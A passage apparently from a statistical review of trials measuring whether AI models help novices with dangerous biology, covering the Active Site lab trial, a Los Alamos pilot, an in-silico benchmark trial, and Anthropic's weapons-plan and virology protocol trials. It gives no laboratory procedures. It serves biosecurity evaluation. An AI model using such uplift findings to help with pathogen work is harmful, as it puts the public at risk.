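The researchers also split four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. (Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had begun, or requesting materials whether or not they were the right ones.

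Another model estimated one odds ratio per task for progress through these steps, assuming that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. The probability that this odds ratio was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks, so AI probably helped people get further. But Hong and colleagues describe the odds ratio as "how much more likely" someone with AI was to reach a later step, which is the same misreading as in the cardiac catheterisation study. This error matters most for cell culture, where many people completed the early steps.

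### How well the summaries fit the data

The paper's abstract reports "no significant difference" in the primary outcome, which is true but not very informative at 36% power. It gives both success rates and the p-value but no effect size or confidence interval for the comparison. Its only interval is for the post hoc ratio of 1.42, so people who read only the abstract can see how uncertain this exploratory result is but not how uncertain the main result is.

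The abstract also concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" completion but brought a "modest performance benefit". The first claim is fair if "substantially" means by more than seven percentage points, but unsupported if it means by a factor of two. The second claim describes the middle of an interval that runs from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The results for cell culture and the intermediate steps make some benefit likely, but they do not establish that the benefit was modest.

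Hong and colleagues also write that their credible interval excludes effects above 2.6-fold. This holds within their statistical model, for an average task and for mid-2025 AI models. The bound is not strongly reassuring, because at 2.6 times the control group's rate, 17% of novices would complete the core tasks. It is also well above 1.8, the upper limit the FDA once required before a diabetes drug could go forward.

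Active Site's summary for the public reports the 5% and 7% success rates, describes the confidence intervals as wide, and puts uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from the post hoc model, though readers will naturally take it as the interval for the comparison of the two success rates. The interval from the actual counts is 0.24 to 2.62. The summary adds that the result gives "some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect, which again is true if the effect is measured in percentage points but doubtful if it is measured as a ratio.

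Other writers simplified the results further. The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, presents a null result as a finding of no effect. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, overstates the benefit by giving only the most favourable of the core tasks and leaving out the 55% who succeeded without AI.

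A co-author of the trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more careful account. He writes that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on completing all three tasks. He thinks the trial was valuable partly because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. As an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find, he gives a gain of 15 percentage points. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would more than triple the success rate, and a trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

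Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### The Los Alamos pilot

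The earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how unstable effect sizes become in a very small study. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. This is a risk ratio of 3, an odds ratio of 6 or a gain of 40 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −16 to 73 points.

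Participants who failed could try again. Counting both attempts, four of the five people with AI succeeded. For the control group, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a total of three out of five, but it says that only one more person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. The risk ratio is 1.3 if the total was three and 2.0 if it was two. Experts gave hints to anyone in either group who was stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done without that help.

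The paper argues that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests at all, because people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends observing in detail how people use AI at each stage. That is good advice for a pilot. In early tests, the researchers noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. They would not have learned this from a table of successes. But observation alone cannot establish an upper limit on uplift.

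It also recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since AI cannot add much if most people succeed without it. But the Active Site trial shows that very hard tasks reveal dramatic effects while making moderate ones hard to detect. Detecting an increase from 2% to 4% with 80% power would take about 900 people per group. The paper also suggests dividing the procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before, which is more useful here. In the Active Site trial, people who had not succeeded at cell culture could not attempt virus production, so the trial produced less evidence about virus production than it could have.

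### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A trial can find little uplift because people lack practical skill that no chatbot can supply, or because the chatbot gives them bad advice. In the second case, newer models might change the result by giving better advice. Hong and colleagues found some support for each explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

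In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at the cloning task. They compared the AI group's chat transcripts with its laboratory notebooks. Before starting practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This part needs no manual skill, so an AI model should be able to help with it.

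According to the trial's records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. This low rate is weak evidence that practical work was the main obstacle, because many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and could still use the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%).

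The analysis makes it much less plausible that poor manual skill explains the trial's result, at least for this task. It does not give a new estimate of uplift, because these figures cover only the AI group, and control participants presumably chose wrong pieces too. The 41% is also uncertain (95% confidence interval about 26% to 59%), and people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose wrong pieces might have failed at the practical work even with the right ones.

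They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the control group. AI would then have raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points, or 1.8-fold. This estimate is probably optimistic, for the reasons above, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

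Researchers still disagree about how much practical inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. By contrast, Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That report covers working scientists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack, so it gives little evidence about how much AI could help novices.

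No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published yet, and Rodriguez and colleagues still refer to such trials as future work. One reason is that these trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside cheaper tests that developers can repeat for every model.

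After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts predate the transcript analysis and may be too low if bad advice was a large part of the problem. But if they are right, another trial with 153 people would probably also give a null result. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% with 80% power would take about 510 people per group.

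## Trials scored on test questions

A trial at a computer costs far less than one in a laboratory, and each participant can attempt dozens of short tasks. In February 2026, researchers from the data company Scale AI, the non-profit SecureBio and two universities published such a trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, and reported that those with AI were "4.16 times more accurate". The effect was large, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a smaller factor.

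### Two groups and eight question sets

The trial had 57 participants. Ten, who had mostly studied humanities or social sciences, answered questions from six sets, alternating between using AI for one task and only the internet for the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and worked on two sets of coding tasks. The researchers assigned each of them to use either AI or only the internet. Participants with AI could use several leading models of 2025, and they sent a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

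| Question set | Tasks | Time limit per task | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | 1 |
| ABC-Bench (coding) | 3 | 5 hours | 15 |
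| Long-Form Virology (coding) | 1 | 13 hours | 15 |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues mention time limits of up to 13 hours. Only one of the 210 tasks had that limit, and 168 had a limit of 90 minutes. Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last guess.

The ten people who answered questions each worked both with and without AI, so an unusually able person raised both sets of scores and did not distort the comparison. But the conditions strictly alternated instead of being randomly assigned, so participants could work out which came next. What they learned from a chatbot on one task may also have helped them on the next task without it, which would make AI look less useful. Participants also knew when they had AI, and the researchers acknowledge that participants' expectations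 may have affected the results.

### Converting the headline figure

In the abstract, the figure of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the results section, Zhang and colleagues call the same interval an "odds-ratio confidence interval" and add that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

Those accuracies are consistent with 4.16 being an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 0.0526, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18.0%. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, accuracy with AI would be 20.8%. The table shows both ends of the interval converted in the same way, assuming the 5% baseline is exact.

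| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 2.63 | 4.16 | 6.87 |
| Accuracy with AI, from a 5% baseline | 12.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| Risk ratio | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.2 | 13.0 | 21.6 |

A correct headline would be that AI made novices about 3.6 times as accurate, raising their accuracy from 5% to 18%. The published wording exaggerates the ratio by about 15%, which is small compared with the width of the interval. The error is much smaller than in the cardiac catheterisation study because correct answers were rare. The finding of a large effect still stands, since accuracy more than doubles even at the lower limit of the interval.

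### A typical question or an average one

Neither 5% nor 17% looks like a simple average of the scores. In the text, Zhang and colleagues give average scores for individual question sets and tasks that range from 5.1% to 58% without AI and from 25% to 78% with it, apart from one coding task on which both groups scored zero. An overall average of 17% with AI would be hard to reach from scores like these.

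The researchers report the two accuracies "after adjusting for variability", which suggests a mixed model. Their appendix describes mixed logistic models for other yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a participant's notes expressed frustration. If they analysed accuracy the same way, 4.16 is a conditional odds ratio, and the 5% and 17% apply to a typical participant facing a typical question. The average over all questions would be higher, because easy questions raise an average more than they raise the typical value.

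The approximation that Xiao and colleagues use for pooled trials shows roughly how much this matters. The next table gives the average accuracy for different amounts of variation in the baselines, assuming that 5% and 4.16 are right for a typical question.

| Standard deviation of baselines (log odds) | Average without AI | Average with AI | Risk ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variation) | 5.0% | 18.0% | 3.6 | 13.0 points |
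| 1 | 7.3% | 21.3% | 2.9 | 13.9 points |
| 2 | 13.0% | 27.3% | 2.1 | 14.3 points |

The bottom row looks most like the scores on the separate question sets. If it is close to the truth, AI roughly doubled the average share of correct answers. The gain of 13 or 14 percentage points hardly changes from row to row, so here it is a safer summary than any ratio.

### How others repeated the figure

The paper's listing for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same wording as the original abstract. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, rounds the figure to "roughly 4x more accurate". That happens to be defensible for a typical question, since 3.6 also rounds to 4. The post's title describes the study as a randomised trial, although ten participants alternated.

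The same post compares this fourfold gain with a 1.4-fold gain in the Active Site laboratory trial and concludes that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That may be true, but the two numbers are poor evidence for it, because the first is an odds ratio for test questions and the second is a risk ratio for a hypothetical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues also found no gain in completion of the core tasks in the laboratory trial.

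*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, notes that Jack Clark's AI newsletter led with the figure of 4.16, and objects that the figure sounds impressive only until one sees the accuracies of 5% and 17%. The objection is fair, but the post itself calls 4.16 an "accuracy improvement", when 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The post also says the effect was larger than in earlier studies, which found little uplift, mainly because the time limits were generous. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since most tasks had a limit of 90 minutes and the only task where AI did not help was the 13-hour one.

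Scale Labs, the company's research arm, avoided the error by leaving the number out of its own summary. It wrote that novices with AI "consistently outperformed" the others, but did not give the accuracy for either condition.

A claim about safeguards changed more as people repeated it. In the results section, 89.6% of participants with AI gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", meaning that an AI model read their notes and found no complaint about refusals or safety filters. In the abstract, this became 89.6% who "reported little difficulty", and in *From Protocol to Pipette*, nearly 90% who reported no difficulty. But not mentioning a difficulty is different from reporting little or none. *Novice Uplift?* points out that most of the questions were also too harmless to trigger a safeguard.

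### Results on separate question sets

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight question sets. The size of the effect varied so much between sets that a different mix of questions would have produced a different overall result.

| Question set or task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
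| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The virology test has the largest ratio in the table, but the absolute difference is larger on the pathogen test and largest on the coding task. A writer could therefore make AI seem most helpful with virology by quoting only the ratios, or with coding by quoting only the differences.

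The scoring rule also inflates the ratios. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, a question can have several correct options, and an answer counts as correct only if the participant picks exactly the right set. Suppose a participant must judge five statements independently to answer a question. Someone who judges 55% of statements correctly will get about 5% of questions right, and someone who judges 77% correctly will get about 27% right. The second person is only 1.4 times as accurate per statement but gets 5.4 times as many questions right. Both ratios are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a single mistake would ruin the real task. Zhang and colleagues also scored these three tests by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and people with AI did better on that measure too, at every half-hourly checkpoint.

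Long-Form Virology, a six-part design problem in virology, is the exception. It was the most sensitive task in the trial, and *Novice Uplift?* describes it as the only one that could plausibly be dangerous. The control group scored slightly higher overall and did better on three of the six parts, while the AI group did better on one.

The researchers attribute this to giving everyone the key scientific paper, which meant nobody had to search the literature. Their explanation is plausible, since AI models tested alone found the right literature without being given the paper. The instructions for human participants also left out a requirement worth three of the ten marks in the last part, so the researchers graded that part on the other seven.

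The result also doesn't show that AI is useless for such work, because only 15 people did the task. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.8 points would run from about −33 to +23 points, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large loss.

On another coding task, "Evasion", both groups scored zero. The ratio of their scores is undefined, so the task can't measure relative uplift. The result is also weak evidence that AI users cannot do the task. If about eight people tried it with AI and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

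### Many answers from few people

The question sets look like a large trial because they produced many answers, but all of the answers came from ten people.

Two people in each condition seem to have answered each virology question, which makes about 120 answers each with and without AI. The scores of 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it then correspond to roughly 33 and 6 correct answers. Even if every answer were independent, the ratio of 5.4 would have a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 2.4 to 12.5, because so few answers without AI were correct.

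Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who is good at searching or at questioning a chatbot will be good at it on every question. Having each person alternate between conditions removes much of this problem by comparing people with themselves, but AI may still help some people more than others.

Across the six sets, the ten people gave nearly 400 answers in each condition. If those answers were independent, a gain from 5% to 18% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But if the true gain varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation alone creates a margin of about seven points with only ten people. Asking each person more questions doesn't reduce that margin, so researchers have to recruit more people.

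A mixed model can account for this if it lets the effect of AI vary between participants. Zhang and colleagues treated that variation as optional in their analysis of participants' notes and dropped it when the model would not fit. If they also left it out of the accuracy analysis, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is probably too narrow for predicting how much AI would help other novices.

The coding tasks had more participants overall, but very few did each task. The "Fragment" scores of 77.8% and 16.7% are consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without it. With those counts, the 61-point gain would have a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 82 points.

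Repeated counting also affects the figure on safeguards. Only 57 people took part, but the percentages for the notes of participants with AI all correspond to whole numbers out of 77 (89.6% is 69 out of 77), and those for the control condition to whole numbers out of 68. The researchers therefore seem to have counted many people more than once, perhaps once for each question set, and "89.6% of participants" is not a share of the people in the trial.

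### Comparisons with experts

Readers cannot tell from a ratio whether 18% is a good score. For four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. On the virology test the experts scored 22.2%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 27.7% for novices with it. AI therefore closed the whole gap between novices and experts on this test. This comparison shows the size of the effect better than "4.16 times" does. It also partly answers the complaint in *Novice Uplift?* that novices with AI were still not competent, since the experts also got most of these questions wrong.

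Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets, including the pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%), but scored lower on the molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%). Some of the novices' leads are uncertain. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, and the experts' score falls within the 95% confidence interval for that result, which is about 20% to 36% even if all the answers were independent.

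Novices who match an expert's score can still lack an expert's judgement. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without AI. AI made their confidence somewhat more accurate, but they still could not reliably tell which of their answers were right. This would matter more in a real project, where each step may depend on the one before.

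The comparison also leaves out experts with AI. It shows how far novices can catch up with experts who lack AI, but not how much AI would add to the experts' abilities.

### Comparisons with models alone

On most of the question sets with data, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using AI. The best models scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 63.3% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. On the virology test, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 37.6%, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, about ten points more than the novices who used it and other models. Gemini's score comes from a separate evaluation, so the comparison is rough. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the same test.

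Many participants could therefore have scored higher by copying the best model's answer. They had several models to choose from, often did not know which to believe, and sometimes replaced a model's correct answer with their own. The measured uplift is an estimate for these users, and someone who trusted the strongest model more would probably gain more. Based on the 37.6% score, copying Gemini's answers would have made a novice about 7.4 times as accurate on the virology test, instead of 5.4 times.

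This is a good reason to include the AI-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. If the model alone scores higher than people who use it, the trial is partly measuring how willing people are to trust the model, and the result could change as soon as they learn to trust it.

The pattern was reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. With 18 questions and one person per question, 27.8% is five correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 51%. The trial therefore gives little evidence that people added anything on these questions either. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the novices "clearly outperformed" the models and suggest that working with a person is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

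## Trials in which graders score written plans

In several trials, participants wrote a plan for a long project with or without an AI model, and experts then scored it, since such a plan has no right answer to check it against. These trials are cheaper than laboratory work and cover more of the steps needed to cause harm than test questions do. They are also harder to interpret, because an average score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the plans would work.

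### The two studies of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first such trials, a RAND exercise in which small teams played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. Experts rated how viable each plan was, and the ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups. Each team produced one plan, so there were far fewer plans to compare than participants, and the study could easily have missed a real difference.

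OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called neither gain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

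Correcting for multiple comparisons guards against results that are significant only by chance. OpenAI measured five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, originality, time taken and self-rated difficulty) in two groups of people, which makes ten comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the ten were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.005.

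In *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the study's correction for multiple comparisons, without which the experts' gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant. He argued that the correction protects against false discoveries, whereas the more serious mistake in a safety study is to overlook a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues later took the same view of misuse research in general.

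Marcus is right that the Bonferroni correction makes a real gain easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 raises experts' scores by 0.6 standard deviations, and there are 25 experts in each group. The study would have about a 55% chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only about a 20% chance at the corrected threshold of 0.005. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness surely are.

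But there is also a good argument for the correction. The experts' accuracy was the most striking of several results, and people who test the most striking result as if it were the only one will often mistake chance for a real effect. If OpenAI had named accuracy among experts as its primary outcome beforehand, that test would have needed no correction.

The dispute matters less when readers consider the size of the gain. An uncorrected p-value below 0.05 means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so for an estimate of 0.88 points, the upper limit is at most about 1.76. If the p-value was only just below 0.05, the data were compatible with gains ranging from almost zero to more than a sixth of the scale.

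### Anthropic's trials

Most of the later evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with new models to describe how it tested them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI developers with such a trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the results as an important update to a 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference.

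The first trial in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The remaining rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In those trials, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a virology protocol. In all the trials, the AI groups used a version of Claude and the control groups had only the internet.

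| Model and task | People with AI | Control group | Mean score with AI v. without | Ratio | Difference | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, weapons plan | 8–10 | 8–10 | 42% ± 11% v. 25% ± 13% | 1.70 | 17 points | In every plan |
| Opus 4, weapons plan | 8–10 | 8–10 | 63% ± 13% v. 25% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points | In every plan |
| Sonnet 3.7, virology | – | – | 40% v. 31%* | 1.32 | 10 points* | 9.6 of 18 |
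| Opus 4, virology | – | – | 50% v. 27%* | 1.82 | 22 points* | 8.4 of 18 |
| Opus 4.5, virology | 10 | 11 | 67% v. 34%* | 1.97 | 33 points* | 5.8 of 18 |
| Opus 4.6, virology | 10 | 6 | – | – | – | 6.6 of 18 |
| Mythos Preview, virology | 12 | The same 6 | – | – | – | 4.3 of 18 |

A dash marks a figure missing from the text of the cards, and an asterisk marks a figure calculated here from the published mean and ratio. A critical failure is an error serious enough to make the whole plan fail.

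In the weapons-plan trial, the Opus 4 group scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group. The card gives each group's score as "± 13%" without defining the term, and the uncertainty in the difference depends on what it means. It is unlikely to be a standard error, because with about nine people per group, nearly everyone would have to score close to zero or close to 100% to produce one that large. If it is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the 95% confidence interval is about 26 to 50 points for the difference and about 1.7 to 3.6 for the ratio of the two groups' scores. If it is the margin of a 95% interval for each group, those ranges widen to about 20 to 56 points and 1.4 to 4.4.

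The gain is therefore too large to dismiss as chance on either plausible reading. Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the card calls the trial controlled but does not report how participants were assigned to groups or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. The comparison between the two models is even weaker, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

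### What a ratio of marks means

The "2.53-fold uplift" is a ratio of average marks, not a risk ratio, so it does not mean that participants with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to write a workable plan.

Ratios are meaningful only on a scale whose zero means "none". Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as ten, because zero Celsius is not an absence of heat. A success rate has a true zero, but a rubric's zero depends on how many marks its designers give for things that almost anyone would get right.

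Suppose a rubric has 96 marks, and plans average 24 without AI and 60 with it, a ratio of 2.5. If 12 of the marks are for basic points that every participant includes, and the designers remove them, the averages become 12 and 48, and the ratio rises to 4. If the designers instead add 24 marks that everyone earns, the averages become 48 and 84, and the ratio falls to 1.75. The plans are identical in all three cases, and the averages always differ by 36 marks.

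The Opus 4 card gives a ratio of 1.53 for the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons-plan task, and attributes that number to Deloitte's updated rubric. Ratios from different versions of a rubric are not comparable unless the graders mark the same plans again.

The difference in average marks does not depend on where the scale's zero is set. But it counts every mark equally, even though ten marks for the hardest part of a plan may matter much more than ten for routine detail.

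Since nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio of marks also can't exceed 100% divided by the control group's mean. If the control group averages 25%, for example, the largest possible ratio is 4. The table shows the score the AI group would need to reach each of three ratios that Anthropic has used as thresholds.

| Control group's mean | Largest possible ratio | Score needed for 2-fold | Score needed for 2.8-fold | Score needed for 5-fold |
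|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% | 70% | Impossible |
| 34% | 2.9 | 68% | 95% | Impossible |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

For the weapons-plan trial, Anthropic judged that uplift of at least fivefold would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable. Fivefold uplift was impossible because the control group's mean score was 25%, so the group with AI help would have needed to average 125%. The maximum possible uplift was fourfold, which would have required a perfect score on every plan written with AI help.

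The card also states the upper threshold as "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" but doesn't define raw uplift. If it means the difference between the two average scores, this threshold was impossible to reach too, because a rise from 25% to 100% is only 75 points. On that reading, the two versions of the threshold match only for a rise from 20% to 100%, which is both a fivefold ratio and a difference of 0.8. If raw uplift means the AI group's own score, the threshold was an achievable 80%, which would have been a ratio of 3.2.

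The lower threshold was attainable, since it required an average score of 70%. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below that threshold of 2.8, but both of the plausible confidence intervals extend past it. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of risk that calls for stronger safeguards, which is the right way to treat an estimate so close to a threshold. If it had only compared 2.53 with 2.8, it would have classed the risk as acceptable.

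### When the control group improves

The virology trials show another weakness of the ratio. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic set two thresholds in advance for an important sign of increased capability: a ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the 18 that the graders checked for. The group with Opus 4.5 missed both, with a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures.

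The trial narrowly missed the first threshold, a ratio of 2. The published mean of 66.8% and the ratio of 1.97 imply a control mean of about 33.9%. A control mean of 33.4% would have made the ratio exactly 2, and one of the 11 people in the control group scoring about six points lower would have been enough to produce it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, chance alone would typically move the average of 11 people by about four points, so a trial of this size cannot distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2.

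From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the difference between the groups grew from about 22 percentage points to about 33. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, which on its own would suggest that the newer model was barely more helpful. It rose so little because the control group also improved, from about 27% to about 34%. According to the card, both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial.

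Anthropic correctly compared each AI group with the control group from its own trial, since otherwise the extra time would count as an effect of the model. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the old control mean would have given a ratio of about 2.4, well above the threshold. But even the correct ratio tends to fall when the control group does better. If future control groups average 50% because they have more time or better search tools, no model will be able to produce a ratio above 2.

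The ratio also doesn't show how many marks participants lost. Those without AI lost about 66% of the marks and those with Opus 4.5 lost about 33%, so a writer could describe the same result as halving the loss. With Opus 4, the loss fell by less than a third. By this measure, Opus 4.5 looks considerably more helpful than Opus 4, although the longer deadline could explain some of the difference.

### Groups of eight to ten

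With so few people, a single participant can change the headline result. Suppose one of the nine people in the weapons-plan control group had been replaced by someone unusually capable who scored 60 percentage points higher. The control mean would have risen from 25% to about 32%, and Opus 4's ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.0.

Trials with small groups can still detect very large effects. If scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, a trial with nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points. The 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the control group is far above that, while Sonnet 4's 17-point gap is borderline. A trial this small would usually miss a difference of a few points between one model and the next, but developers need to detect such differences to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

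The trial of Mythos Preview used the same control group, six people with only the internet, for both that model and Opus 4.6. If those six happened to be weak, both models would seem to help more than they do. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote "significantly better" protocols than the control group, but gives no p-value or interval in the text.

The same trial shows how hard it is to compare models across trials. People with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.8 the earlier card gives for Opus 4.5. (The Mythos Preview card gives 5.6 for the same Opus 4.5 trial, without explaining the change.) The newer model was probably not worse. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, although everyone was limited to 16 hours of work. With ten people per group, a difference of about one failure could also easily be due to chance.

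### Better plans and workable plans

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had stopped using the ratio as its benchmark for this task. It now considers a result notable only if the AI group averages fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. Counting critical failures is an improvement, because a plan with one fatal error will not work, even if it earns 90% of the marks and a plan that might work earns only 70%.

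The change also made the benchmark much harder to reach. The group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, below the earlier threshold of 4.5. This result would have counted as an important signal under the criteria in the Opus 4.5 card, but it did not under the new benchmark.

One argument for the new number is that scientists have already published the recovery of the virus in the task. Another is that Anthropic had called the earlier thresholds highly conservative and warned that it might revise them. However, the earlier card says its thresholds were registered before the trial, and the later card doesn't say this about the new benchmark. When a threshold changes between trials, a report should give the result against both the old and the new one.

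No participant in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best from the Opus 4.6 group. This is only moderately reassuring, because only 12 people had Mythos Preview, and even with no successes among them, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as 26%.

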